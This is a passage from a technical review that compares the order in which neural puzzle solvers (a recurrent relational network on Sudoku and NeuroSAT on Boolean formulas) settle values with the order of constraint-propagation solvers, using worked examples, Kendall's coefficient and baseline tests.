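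Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, use a readout that avoids the swapped labels. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on random formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and computed the direction in which the literal vectors vary most, averaged over all rounds and all formulas of one type. This direction accounts for about 90 percent of the variation. They count a literal as true if its value along this direction is positive. Depending on the type of formula, an average of 2.0 to 7.3 percent of the readings are contradictory because a literal and its negation fall on the same side of zero. In those cases, they set the literal with the larger value to true. The direction stays the same throughout a run, so assignments from different rounds can be compared directly.

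*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023), a benchmark of graph neural networks for satisfiability, uses the clustering method as well as a simpler one for networks trained to predict assignments. Each network's output function computes a number between 0 and 1 for a variable from the vectors of its literal and that literal's negation. The benchmark applies this function after every round and counts a formula as solved if any resulting assignment satisfies it. This is too generous for a trace, because a network could reach a solution and then leave it. The training loss also uses only the vectors from the last round, so these networks, unlike the Sudoku network, were not trained to give correct readings in earlier rounds.

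### When does a value count as fixed?

A variable's fixing round is the first round after which its decoded value no longer changes. If a cell's decoded digits over eight rounds are 4, 7, 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, the digit 7 first appears in round 2, but the fixing round is 5.

The fixing round can be identified only after the run ends. In this example the cell looks settled in round 3 but changes in the next round. By contrast, a value that a solver deduces before any guess is final as soon as it is deduced. A network's measured fixing round can also depend on when the researcher stops the run. Palm and colleagues report that their network solved 94.1 percent of the 17-clue puzzles after 32 rounds and 96.6 percent after 64. Some cells therefore changed after round 32, and stopping there would have given them the wrong fixing round. For a comparison, researchers should run the network well past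 the last change. They should also keep failed runs separate, because a network can settle on a wrong digit.

The most probable digit may also be only slightly more probable than the others. If 7 has a probability of 0.12 in a cell and the other eight digits have 0.11 each, the decoded value is 7, although a solver would regard the cell as open. Under a stricter definition, a cell is fixed from the round in which one digit's probability reaches a threshold, say 0.95, and stays at or above it in all later rounds. If 7 is the most probable digit throughout and its probabilities are 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99, the fixing round is 1 without the threshold and 4 with it.

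Mojžíšek and colleagues describe a similar threshold for formulas. Variables with values close enough to 0 or 1 receive a truth value, the others stay unassigned, and unit propagation continues from this partial assignment. NeuroSAT has no probabilities, but a literal's distance from zero along the direction that Shoham and colleagues found could replace them. Shoham and colleagues report that NeuroSAT only changes literals with values between −2 and 2. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so a claim about order should hold for several thresholds.

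### What the decoded values can miss

The Sudoku network's output function leaves room for the hidden computation that Palm and colleagues suggest. It uses a single table of parameters to compute nine scores from the 96 numbers in a cell's hidden state, so the state can change in at least 87 independent directions without affecting any of the scores.

A fixing round shows when a value reached the output for good, but the network may have computed it earlier. If a network fixes d before c, it may still have used c to find d and output c only later. NeuroSAT's clustering test is even narrower, since it compares literals along one direction out of 128. Shoham and colleagues found that two directions account for about 98 percent of the variation in the vectors, which leaves less room for hidden computation than 128 independent numbers would, though small variations may also matter.

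### Putting a solver's steps into rounds

Running the solver in rounds, like the networks, can remove the part of its order that comes only from its list. In each round, the solver finds every deduction that the current domains allow and applies them all at once. Values fixed in the same round count as tied. This is close to Mackworth's AC-1, except that no deduction may use a result from the same round.

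*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a paper on networks that fill in blanks in any order, uses a Sudoku solver that also works in stages, but it lists the cells within each stage row by row instead of treating them as tied. A network that filled the same cells from the bottom up would seem to disagree with this solver, although the puzzle gives no reason to prefer either order.

Round numbers can still order values that do not depend on each other. For example, suppose the clauses are (a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c), (e) and (¬e ∨ f). Unit propagation fixes a and e in round 1, b and f in round 2, and c in round 3. The round numbers put e before b, but b does not depend on e. They order eight of the ten pairs of variables, but in only four of those pairs does the solver need one value to deduce the other. The strictest comparison uses only these four.

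The comparison should also leave out a Sudoku's clues, because both methods have them from the start. A 17-clue puzzle has 64 open cells, which form 2,016 pairs with each other and 1,088 pairs with the clues. If the clues count as fixed first in both orders, the orders agree on all 1,088 pairs with the clues. A network that filled the open cells in random order would then score about 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

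The comparison should include only values that a solver deduces before it guesses, because values it sets after a guess depend on that guess. This rules out NeuroSAT's training formulas, in which unit propagation cannot fix any values at the start.

### Measuring the agreement

The scale just mentioned is Kendall's coefficient, a standard measure of how similar two orders are. It is the share of item pairs on which the orders agree minus the share on which they disagree. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders −1, and random orders 0 on average.

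Given the clauses (a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬c ∨ d), unit propagation fixes a, b, c and d in rounds 1 to 4, and each value after the first depends on the one before. If a network fixes a in round 3, b in round 5, c in round 9 and d in round 8, its order matches that of unit propagation for five of the six pairs and differs for c and d, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The coefficient depends only on the order, so it isn't affected by the network taking nine rounds and the solver four.

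A simple way to handle ties is to leave out the pairs that the solver ties. Pairs that only the network ties stay in the total but count as neither agreement nor disagreement.

A coefficient of 0.67 is weak evidence with only four variables, because four of their 24 possible orders score at least that much. A random order would therefore do as well one time in six. A serious comparison would need longer chains and many problems.

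The orders disagree on c and d. Unit propagation can't fix d before c, but other methods can. The variables a, b and c each occur once negated and once unnegated, while d occurs only unnegated. The 1962 rule for variables that occur with only one sign would therefore set d to true immediately. So would a majority vote, which gives each variable the sign with which it occurs more often. Shoham and colleagues found that, on their formulas, NeuroSAT's decoded assignment after the first round matched this majority vote exactly. Every clause in those formulas has three literals, so after one round a literal's vector can depend only on how many clauses contain it.

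### Why agreement alone is weak evidence

Even a high coefficient over many problems would not show that a network propagates constraints. A Sudoku cell whose neighbours already hold seven different digits has only two candidates, so a solver tends to fill it early. A method that simply filled the cells with the fewest candidates in the starting grid first would agree with the solver on the order of many pairs of cells, without following any chain of deductions.

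Some solver orders have this overlap built in. The solver in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) has seven strategies and tries the easier ones first, so it fills cells roughly from easy to hard. An experiment by Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues in *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) also suggests that a solver's order makes digits easier to predict. They trained networks to fill Sudoku grids one cell at a time, after revealing 30 percent of the empty cells. When the conventional solver TDoku chose the next cell and the network chose only the digit, the network got 98.60 percent of digits right at an early point in training. Networks that filled the grid row by row or in a fixed random order got 96.46 and 96.70 percent. Each method was run only once, but any network that settles easy cells first can be expected to agree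 partly with TDoku.

A comparison therefore needs a baseline that reflects how easy each cell or variable is but uses no deduction. For Sudoku, one can rank the open cells by their number of candidates in the starting grid and compute the coefficient between this ranking and the solver's order. The network's order has to have a higher coefficient with the solver's order than this ranking does. A stricter test uses only pairs of cells that start with the same number of candidates but that the solver fixes in different rounds. If the network puts most of these pairs in the solver's order, the starting number of candidates cannot be the reason. For formulas, the majority vote is a natural baseline, because a variable whose majority value happens to match the final assignment can have a fixing round of 1 without any deduction.

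There seems to be no published study that compares fixing rounds with a solver's order in this way, for either the recurrent relational network or NeuroSAT. The nearest is a second experiment by Gritsaev and colleagues, with a network that learned its own order for filling cells. On 1,024 puzzles, they checked at each step how often the network's preferred cell, or one of its top five, was the cell that TDoku would choose next. Their baseline was a random choice, which with 50 open cells would match TDoku 2 percent of the time with one try and 10 percent with five. They conclude that such a network can agree with the solver to a nontrivial degree without reproducing its order. During training, the network settled into filling the grid one 3×3 box at a time, and its top-five agreement dropped.

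This experiment has a baseline for chance agreement, but not for agreement that arises because some cells are easier to fill. TDoku also gives only one next cell, so an equally good deduction in another cell counts as a miss. Gritsaev and colleagues inserted the correct digit after every step, so the results do not show what the network does after a mistake.

### Removing a given

A stronger test is to change the puzzle and predict which cells will respond. In the easier puzzles of Palm and colleagues, a researcher can take out one of the added solution digits, and the puzzle will still have only one solution. The test has three steps:

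1. Run the solver in rounds with and without the digit, and list the cells that it fixes later, or not at all, without it.
2. Run the network on both puzzles and record the fixing rounds.
3. Check whether the delay in the network is larger for the cells on the list than for the other open cells.

For example, a clue might leave its neighbour B with only a 7, and that 7 might leave C, which is not a neighbour of the clue, with only a 9. If the solver has no other way to deduce these digits, removing the clue delays both B and C. Counting candidates in the starting grid predicts a delay for B but not for C, because the clue never removed any of C's candidates directly. The count may also predict a delay that the solver doesn't show, when a neighbour has a second, independent reason for its digit.

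The test has to use decoded digits, since removing a clue can change every cell's hidden state within two rounds. A puzzle with fewer clues is usually harder, so all cells may settle a little later. Removing other clues from the same puzzle, one at a time, would measure this general delay. Running the solver once with the pairwise rules and once with all-different consistency gives two different lists. The list that better matches the network's behaviour would indicate which kind of deduction the network resembles.

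Removing a clause from a formula can create new solutions, so a variable might change only because the formula no longer forces its value. Adding a clause that already follows from the formula avoids this because the solutions stay the same. If (c) is added to the four-clause chain, unit propagation fixes c in round 1 and d in round 2, while a and b are fixed in the same rounds as before. A network that works in the same way should fix d earlier than before, but not b.

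Shoham and colleagues tried a related change on NeuroSAT. They generated formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses around a solution chosen in advance, and in each they picked three variables whose values are the same in every solution. They then made the formula unsatisfiable by adding one clause that these values make false. In their plots, the three variables moved into the zone near zero where NeuroSAT still changes values. Literals from clauses in which one of the three had been the only true literal also stood out. When they picked three variables without a forced value, the formula stayed satisfiable and the plots showed no such effect. Shoham and colleagues judged 100 such plots by eye. The plots show that NeuroSAT responds to a single added clause at the variables involved, but they don't show the order in which the response spreads.

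## Does the Sudoku network follow the order of constraint propagation?

The network largely follows the order of constraint propagation in the one puzzle for which a full run has been published. It first makes the same eliminations as arc consistency. After that, it settles nearly the same cells early and late as a solver that enforces all-different consistency. But it removes digits gradually and unevenly, and it settles some cells much earlier or later than the solver does.

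### How many steps the network needs

Palm and colleagues plotted the share of test puzzles solved after each step (their word for a round). Even puzzles with 33 clues need about 10 steps. With 17 clues, the network continues to solve more puzzles beyond the 32 steps used in training, and running it for 64 steps reduces the unsolved share from 5.9 to 3.4 percent.

"Recurrent Relational Networks" also reports results for a version of the network trained with a single step, which did not solve any Sudoku. A second single-step version added up the states of all 81 cells and predicted the whole grid from the sum. It had more than four times as many parameters but also solved none of the 17-clue puzzles.

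Information from any clue can reach every cell within two steps, so distance cannot explain why the network needs another eight steps on an easy puzzle or another thirty on a hard one.

The network may need many steps because some digits depend on others, as in constraint propagation, or because each step moves the probabilities only part of the way to their final values, as in an iterative numerical method. The accuracy curves are compatible with both explanations, but the easy puzzles suggest that the second plays some part. A puzzle with 33 clues has only 48 open cells, many with few candidates, so a classical solver will often finish it in fewer than ten rounds.

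The number of clues is also a poor measure of how many deductions depend on each other. *Combinatorial Explorations in Su-Doku* (2008) points out that even a 17-clue puzzle can be easy if the first round of propagation gets far enough. Simonis's results with hidden singles support this. Finding out how the network reaches its answers requires looking at the grids between the first step and the last.

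### One puzzle, solved by propagation

The supplement to "Recurrent Relational Networks" prints a 17-clue puzzle with the network's probabilities at steps 0, 1, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The puzzle is on the left and its solution on the right:

```
4 . . | . . . | 6 9 .        4 2 1 | 7 8 5 | 6 9 3
. . 3 | 2 . 4 | . . .        9 6 3 | 2 1 4 | 7 8 5
. . . | . . . | . 1 .        7 8 5 | 9 3 6 | 2 1 4
------+-------+------        ------+-------+------
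. 3 9 | . . . | . . 2        5 3 9 | 1 4 7 | 8 6 2
. . . | 8 . . | 5 . .        6 4 7 | 8 2 9 | 5 3 1
. 1 . | . . . | . . .        2 1 8 | 6 5 3 | 9 4 7
------+-------+------        ------+-------+------
. . . | . 9 1 | . . .        3 7 6 | 5 9 1 | 4 2 8
8 . . | . . . | . . .        8 9 4 | 3 7 2 | 1 5 6
. . . | . 6 . | . . .        1 5 2 | 4 6 8 | 3 7 9
```

Palm and colleagues do not compare these grids with a solver, so the solver's steps below come from a hand calculation. Cells are named by row and column, so r3c7 is the cell in row 3, column 7.

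Arc consistency on pairs of cells fills none of the 64 open cells. They start with 576 candidates between them, and the clues remove 264, leaving 312. Cell r2c7 has two candidates left, 7 and 8, and every other open cell has at least three. Since no open cell is down to a single candidate, the pairwise rules can't remove any more.

Hidden singles fill five cells. In the top right box, the 2 cannot go in row 2 or column 9, which already have a 2, so it must go in r3c7. By similar reasoning, r6c3 and r9c6 are the only cells left for the 8 in their boxes. With r3c7 taken, r3c9 is the only cell in row 3 that can hold the 4. That leaves r1c9 as the only place for the 3 in the top right box. After that, no hidden singles remain, and 59 cells are still open.

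All-different consistency can rule out more digits from there. The cells r2c7, r2c8 and r2c9 have only the digits 5, 7 and 8 between them, so no other cell in row 2 can hold these digits, which leaves only 1 for r2c5. In the top middle box, 6 and 9 can go only in r3c4 and r3c6, so all other digits can be removed from those two cells.

The next table shows, round by round, how the solver completes the puzzle without guessing. In each round, it applies all-different consistency separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, starting from the domains left by the previous round.

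| Round | Cells filled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (the clues' digits disappear from their neighbours) | 64 |
| 2 | r1c9, r2c5, r3c7, r3c9, r6c3, r9c6 | 58 |
| 3 | r1c3, r3c5, r7c1, r9c1 | 54 |
| 4 | r1c2, r1c5, r2c1, r3c2, r4c4, r5c6, r5c9 | 47 |
| 5 | r2c2, r3c6, r5c8, r6c4, r6c6 | 42 |
| 6 | r3c4, r6c7, r8c6, r8c7 | 38 |
| 7 | r4c7, r4c8, r6c8, r6c9, r8c4, r9c7 | 32 |
| 8 | r2c7, r4c5, r7c7 | 29 |
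| 9 | r5c1, r6c1 | 27 |
| 10 | r4c1, r6c5, r9c4 | 24 |
| 11 | r3c1, r4c6, r5c5, r8c5 | 20 |
| 12 | r1c6, r3c3, r7c4, r8c8 | 16 |
| 13 | r1c4, r2c8, r7c2, r7c8, r7c9, r8c9, r9c8, r9c9 | 8 |
| 14 | r2c9, r5c2, r7c3, r8c2, r8c3, r9c2, r9c3 | 1 |
| 15 | r5c3 | 0 |

Some of these cells depend on each other in a chain. The 1 in r2c5 rules out a 1 in r5c5, so r5c9 is the only place left for a 1 in row 5. This leaves r5c6 as the only place for the 9 in that row. Now column 6 has its 9, so r3c6 must be 6, and r3c4 must be 9. The chain takes the solver from round 2 to round 6.

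### What the network's grids show

The supplement prints all nine digits in every open cell, with a larger font for digits the network considers more probable. The font size scales non-linearly so that digits with small probabilities stay legible. Here, a digit counts as a candidate while it is readable in print, and a cell counts as settled once only one digit is readable. This threshold is rough, and because the supplement shows the grid only every four steps, the step at which a cell settles is also approximate.

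At step 0, before the cells exchange any messages, each of the 64 open cells shows all nine digits. At step 1, each shows exactly the digits that arc consistency leaves. The paper's main text prints the top row of another puzzle, and there too the network removes the given 6 and 4 from the other cells in the first step.

Training rewards this elimination, since a cell's loss falls when the network divides the probability among fewer digits. Every clue needed for this is in one of the cell's neighbours, so one round of messages is enough. The exact match at step 1 is only weak evidence that the network propagates constraints, because any reasonable method would start by using the clues this way.

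The later grids are more informative. The table follows ten cells:

| Cell | Digit | Solver's round | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r3c7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| r6c3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| r1c9 | 3 | 2 | 3, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| r2c5 | 1 | 2 | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r7c1 | 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| r5c6 | 9 | 4 | 2, 3, 6, 9 | 3, 9 | 3, 9 | 9 |
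| r3c4 | 9 | 6 | 6, 9 | 6, 9 | 6, 9 | 9 |
| r3c3 | 5 | 12 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| r1c4 | 7 | 13 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 7 |
| r7c2 | 7 | 13 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 7 | 4, 5, 7 | 5, 7 |

By step 4, exactly three cells have settled: r3c7, r6c3 and r9c6. These are the first three hidden singles. The next two cells in the sequence each have two candidates left, 3 and 4 in r3c9 and 3 and 7 in r1c9.

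At the same step, the network has already made eliminations that hidden singles can't produce. It has removed 5, 7 and 8 from r2c1 and r2c2, leaving 1, 6 and 9 in r2c1 and 6 and 9 in r2c2. These are exactly the digits that remain once 5, 7 and 8 are restricted to r2c7, r2c8 and r2c9. Only 6 and 9 remain in r3c4, and only 3, 6 and 9 in r3c6. A solver limited to singles stops after five digits in this puzzle, but the network's grids show no corresponding stop.

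The network has to find such patterns in messages between pairs of cells. One message isn't enough to rule out 7 for r2c1, because each of the three cells on the right might hold another digit. But r2c1 adds up the messages from all three, and the sum can encode that 5, 7 and 8 must go in those cells.

The same deduction should also have removed 5, 7 and 8 from r2c5, which has the same three neighbours on the right as r2c1 and r2c2, but all three digits are still readable there at step 4. Similarly, 2 is still readable in r3c3 after the network has placed it in r3c7, and three cells in row 6 still show an 8 after the network has placed it in r6c3. A solver deletes such digits by the next round. The leftovers in rows 3 and 6 may just be a lag of a step or two, but the difference between r2c5 and the two cells to its left shows that the network doesn't apply the deduction evenly along the row.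 The design allows for this because each message depends on the state of the cell that receives it.

The gradual removal of digits would be hard to see in a plot of only each cell's most probable digit, because every cell holds some digit from the start and the plot cannot show when a candidate has been ruled out. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) prints grids of this kind for a different recurrent network. In a puzzle with 23 clues, 31 of the 81 cells were correct at the first step, then 53, 60, 74 and finally all 81. Only eight of the first 31 were not clues, about as many as random digits would get right.

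### Early and late cells

At step 8, the network shows a single digit in 15 cells of the worked puzzle. The solver has filled a similar number, 17, after round 4. The two groups share 14 cells, whereas two random groups of these sizes would share about four.

Three of the solver's cells are missing from the network's group. Two of them, r5c6 and r5c9, are down to two digits. The third, r9c6, had settled on 8 by step 4 but seems to show a small 2 again at step 8.

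The agreement is even closer near the end. At step 16, the network still has 16 cells open: most of the bottom three rows, plus r2c8, r2c9, r5c2 and r5c3. The solver also has 16 cells open after round 12, and 15 of them are the same. The exception is that the network still has r7c4 open, while the solver still has r1c4 open. By step 20, the network shows one digit in every cell, and all of them are correct.

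The cells that settle early suggest that the network isn't simply filling those with the fewest starting candidates first. In this puzzle, 23 cells start with four candidates or fewer, but only four of these are among the 15 cells that settle by step 8. A random choice of 15 cells would include five or six. The cell with the fewest candidates, r2c7, starts with two and still shows both at step 12, and the solver does not fill it until round 8. But r6c3 starts with six candidates and is among the first to settle in both the network and the solver.

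The number of candidates predicts the late cells slightly better. Of the 18 cells with six or seven candidates, seven are among the 16 that the network leaves until last. A random choice of 18 cells would include four or five of those 16, and the solver's order predicts 15 of them. In this puzzle, the order of deduction predicts the network's order much better than the starting number of candidates does.

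This is only one puzzle, and Palm and colleagues chose it to illustrate how their network works. They published their code, so other researchers could repeat the comparison on thousands of puzzles, using the exact probabilities at every step instead of font sizes.

### Where the orders differ

Three of the cells that the network settles late belong to the chain described earlier. The solver fills r5c6 in round 4, r3c6 in round 5 and r3c4 in round 6. At step 12, the network still shows both 3 and 9 in r5c6, and both 6 and 9 in each of r3c6 and r3c4. It settles all three by step 16.

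The three disagreements probably share one cause, the late 9 in r5c6. Until that 9 is certain, all-different consistency can't decide between 6 and 9 in the other two cells, so its delay would hold up both. The rest of the chain is also in the right order, since the 1 in r2c5 has settled by step 8 and the 1 in r5c9 by step 12, both before the 9 in r5c6. A fixed ranking of easy and hard cells wouldn't explain why the later cells of a chain are delayed together with an earlier one.

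The network is also ahead of the solver on some cells. It settles r3c3 on 5 by step 8, while the solver needs 12 rounds. But the solver would fix r3c3 in round 4 if it also made the following deduction. Once r6c3 holds 8, the 5 in the middle left box can only go in r4c1 or r6c1. Both are in column 1, so no other cell in that column, including r3c1, can hold a 5.

All-different consistency misses this deduction because it treats each row, column and box separately. Simonis's additional constraints, which link a row to a box, use the same kind of overlap. The network's messages don't pass through separate rows and boxes, so it might well combine them, but the printed grids don't confirm that it does. At step 8, r3c1 still shows a readable 5 along with 7 and 9, although the shorter deduction depends on eliminating that 5. The network may have given the 5 in r3c1 a low probability by then, or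 it may have favoured 5 in r3c3 for some weaker reason that happened to be right.

The network settles the rest of column 1 (r4c1, r5c1 and r6c1) by step 12, while r3c4 and r3c6 are still open. The solver works in the opposite order, filling r3c4 and r3c6 before it reaches the three column 1 cells in rounds 9 and 10.

How well the network agrees with a solver also depends on which solver is used. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, the constraint-propagation order comes from a solver that fills singles for as long as it can. It then guesses in the cell with the fewest candidates, breaking ties by reading order and trying smaller digits first. On this puzzle, it would run out of singles after five digits, with two candidates each in r1c6 and r2c7. It would then try 5 in r1c6, which is correct. That cell would be sixth in the solver's order, but the network leaves it open until after step 12. The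 pairwise rules fill no cells, so they give no order to compare with.

### Solving time and chains of deductions

A different test compares whole puzzles instead of cells. If a network makes deductions one after another, it should take longer on puzzles that need longer chains of deductions. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, ran this test on the puzzles of Palm and colleagues, but with a different kind of network, whose layers form a closed loop. The network starts from a blank state and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in each layer to reduce their mismatch with the previous layer's predictions, until the numbers stop changing. One pass of adjustments around the loop is called a sweep.

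Each test puzzle was graded by its chain depth, the number of rounds a simple solver needs. In each round, this solver fills every cell that has one candidate left and every hidden single. If it finds neither, it is given one correct digit. The chain depth was then recorded alongside the first sweep at which the network's whole grid was correct and stayed correct.

Puzzles with longer chains of deductions generally took more sweeps. The Spearman correlation between chain length and number of sweeps was 0.85, where 1 would mean that both rank the puzzles in the same order. Salvatori and Forasassi write that the network behaves as if it carried out the deductions one after the other.

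They also built a version that works in stages, each starting from the previous stage's answer. It has a tenth of the parameters but solved more puzzles, 85.7 percent against 68.2 percent when each network had one attempt per puzzle. However, its solving time correlated only weakly with chain depth (0.32), and it solved 80 percent of the puzzles in the first stage. Part of the drop in correlation is probably due to measuring solving time in stages, since each stage contains many sweeps and puzzles solved in the same stage count as equal. The network could still be following chains of deductions within the first stage, which the stage count would not show.

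The correlation of 0.85 is strong, but it does not show that the network fills cells in the solver's order. Puzzles with longer chains tend to be harder in other ways, such as having fewer clues, so any method that works more slowly on hard puzzles would also produce a positive correlation. The free digits also make chain depth less exact. For example, the worked puzzle would get its first free digit in the fourth round, where a solver with all-different consistency could continue without it.

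A long solving time also does not always mean a long chain of deductions. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two small recurrent networks on 1,000 very hard puzzles from a Sudoku players' forum. Both networks normally run for 16 steps. Running them for 512 raised the share of puzzles solved from 59.2 to 87.5 percent for one network and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent for the other. In the first network, half of the late solutions came after step 62. The puzzles that remained unsolved had a slightly lower median difficulty rating than the others, so the ratings did not explain which puzzles the networks failed to solve.

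Krishna and colleagues also measured how much the internal state changed at each step. In puzzles that the first network solved late, the change stayed roughly constant until the solution appeared, jumped at that step, and then fell to a fraction of its earlier level. In one of the state's two parts, the jump was larger than any earlier change in 99.3 percent of these puzzles. A network that added one deduction after another would likely show several moderate changes before the solution. This pattern looks more like a long search that ends suddenly.

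The recurrent relational network's run on the worked puzzle looks different, at least in its printed digits. It has settled 3 cells by step 4, 15 by step 8, 48 by step 16 and all 64 by step 20. Between steps 8 and 16, it gets about as far as the solver does in rounds 5 to 12, or one solver round per step on average. But this puzzle needs no guessing. The forum puzzles are among the hardest that players have collected, and many of them probably can't be solved by such propagation alone.

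## Does NeuroSAT fix variables as unit propagation does?

The published runs of NeuroSAT don't look like unit propagation. Values don't spread in a chain from one variable to the next. For most of a run no solution can be read out, and then a complete one appears within a few rounds. But this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because these formulas have no single-literal clauses from which unit propagation could start, and NeuroSAT's training favours a sudden change in its votes.

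### The switch

Selsam and colleagues plot the literal votes for a satisfiable formula with 20 variables over 24 rounds. For several rounds, nearly all 40 literals have slightly negative votes, which count weakly towards "unsatisfiable". Then a few scattered literals turn positive, too few to affect the mean. Suddenly all the votes become strongly positive, and after that they converge. The network seems to behave similarly on every satisfiable formula it classifies correctly. When it predicts "unsatisfiable", the votes stay weakly negative for as long as it runs.

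A positive vote does not mean that a literal is true, so the scattered literals with early positive votes are not necessarily the first variables to be fixed. Selsam and colleagues don't report whether these literals had anything in common, such as occurring in short clauses.

Their second plot shows the literal vectors for a formula with 40 variables at every other round from 12 to 26. The vectors are reduced to two dimensions, and each literal is coloured by its truth value in the solution the network eventually reaches. The two colours are mixed until the switch near the end, when they separate into two clusters.

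On test formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT classifies 85 percent correctly after 26 rounds. It is right on 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. The clustering decoder recovers a solution for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, so a "satisfiable" verdict nearly always comes with a readable solution. NeuroSAT makes more errors on satisfiable formulas because it answers "unsatisfiable" until it switches to "satisfiable", and on some formulas it has not yet switched after 26 rounds.

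NeuroSAT often needs many more rounds to solve larger formulas. With 200 variables, it solves under 10 percent of the satisfiable formulas in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25 percent in 104 rounds. Selsam and colleagues also ran it for 512 rounds on 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode problems on small graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that neighbours differ. The decoder found solutions for 85 percent of these formulas, which have over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable ones.

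Extra rounds do not fully make up for training on smaller formulas. Mojžíšek and colleagues gave two networks up to 100 rounds on test formulas with 400 variables. The network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved 3 percent of the satisfiable test formulas, while the one trained on up to 100 variables solved 36.5 percent.

Distance in the graph doesn't explain the long delay before the switch. In a 40-variable formula, each variable occurs in about 24 clauses, so it shares a clause with most of the other variables. Information can travel between almost any two variables within two rounds.

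### Why unit propagation has nowhere to start

A Sudoku written as a formula has a one-literal clause for each given digit, and unit propagation can start from these. In NeuroSAT's training and test formulas, every clause has at least two literals, so unit propagation cannot start and there is no order of deductions to compare with the network's.

A solver has to guess, and its first guess usually forces few other values. A 40-variable formula with 200 clauses has about 24 clauses of two literals, so each of the 80 literals occurs in 0.6 of them on average. Guessing a value makes one literal false, which forces 0.6 other values on average. Each of those forces another 0.6, and so on, for a total of about 1.5 forced values. This is consistent with how often MiniSat has to undo its guesses on these formulas.

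Later guesses have more effect because earlier ones have shortened many of the longer clauses. Once each new value forces more than one other value on average, a single guess can fill in much of the formula or lead to a contradiction. A solver can therefore also finish suddenly, so the suddenness of NeuroSAT's switch does not by itself rule out something like propagation. But a solver that is about to finish has already fixed some values by guessing and propagation. If NeuroSAT worked similarly, a group of literals should separate early, and the plotted vectors show no such group.

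A direct test would use formulas that do contain one-literal clauses. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) nearly ran such a test in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*. They generated Sudoku puzzles as formulas, but simplified them by unit propagation before giving them to the network, which removed the chains that start from the givens. An average of about 246 variables per puzzle remained. Their simplified NeuroSAT solved 17.5 percent of 200 such puzzles in one run of 1,000 rounds, and 47 percent when they ran it from 32 different random starting vectors.

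Adding one-literal clauses to the original network's input would not be a fair test either. NeuroSAT's training formulas contained no such clauses, so the network might fail to propagate from one only because it was not trained on them. A fair test would require training the network on formulas that include some.

### Why the votes would switch suddenly anyway

The way Selsam and colleagues build their formulas gives a reason for the sudden change in votes. Every unsatisfiable formula in the training data was satisfiable until the generator added the last clause, so it has an assignment that violates only that clause. To classify the formula correctly, the network has to keep its mean vote negative even if its vectors come to represent such an assignment.

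For the satisfiable formula in the same pair, the mean vote has to be positive. Training therefore pushes the votes to distinguish an assignment that violates no clauses from one that violates a single clause. It does not in itself reward reducing the number of violated clauses from twenty to one. The votes could therefore change all at once even if the assignment had been improving steadily since the first round. Selsam and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from how they generate the formula pairs.

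It explains the votes better than it explains the vectors, which could in principle separate earlier. Selsam and colleagues write that the true and false literals cannot be linearly separated before the switch, but this can only apply to the two dimensions in their plot of the vectors. The formula has 80 literals and each vector has 128 numbers, so in the full space a flat boundary can separate almost any 80 points into any two groups.

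For the same reason, a researcher who searched all 128 dimensions for a boundary between true and false literals would almost certainly find one, even in random vectors. A boundary shows that a round contains information about the solution only if it comes from other formulas. The fixed direction that Shoham and colleagues computed over many runs meets this condition. It gives an assignment from the first round on, but the first round's assignment is only the majority vote.

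### The same architecture with other targets

A variant of NeuroSAT predicts, for each literal, whether some solution makes it true. Its predictions became reasonable within a few rounds, with no sudden switch. Selsam and colleagues describe its accuracy as high but give no figures. It accepted some impossible literals and rejected some possible ones, whereas NeuroSAT itself rarely calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

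Each literal contributes separately to the variant's loss, so getting any one of them right lowers the loss. The variant also doesn't have to settle on one solution. In the formula (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), each of the four literals is true in one of the two solutions, so the correct prediction is "possible" for all of them. NeuroSAT's vectors eventually represent one particular solution, so when a formula has several, the variables' values must all come from the same one. Some of the suddenness may come from settling on that solution.

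If the variant finds that x is possible and ¬x is not, then x is true in every solution. Unit propagation before any guess is meant to draw the same kind of conclusion, but it cannot draw any on these formulas. A trace of the variant would be more natural to compare with a solver than NeuroSAT's votes are. The order in which the variant recognises forced literals would be especially interesting, but Selsam and colleagues do not report it.

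Selsam and colleagues also trained a network, NeuroUNSAT, on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained a small group of clauses that contradict each other, known as an unsatisfiable core. NeuroUNSAT classified all test formulas correctly. Its votes become strongly negative when the formula contains such a core, which never happens in NeuroSAT. In 98 percent of cases, the literals of the core form a cluster of their own, so decoding the clusters as "true" and "false" would give a meaningless assignment. Selsam and colleagues think that NeuroUNSAT may just be memorising the three kinds of core in its training data.

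### Is there a partial solution before the switch?

The switch may mean that the network settles all the variables together, or that it settles them gradually in a form that the votes and the plot don't show. Selsam and colleagues lean towards the first reading. When they discuss whether NeuroSAT could guide a conventional solver, they write that it is unclear whether the network provides any useful information before it finds a solution.

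Later experiments suggest that NeuroSAT does fix variables as unit propagation does. Mojžíšek and colleagues retrained networks on three different targets, using NeuroSAT's graph and LSTM updates, and counted the clauses that the decoded assignments left unsatisfied. The formulas have 40 variables and about 228 clauses, of which a random assignment leaves about 21 unsatisfied.

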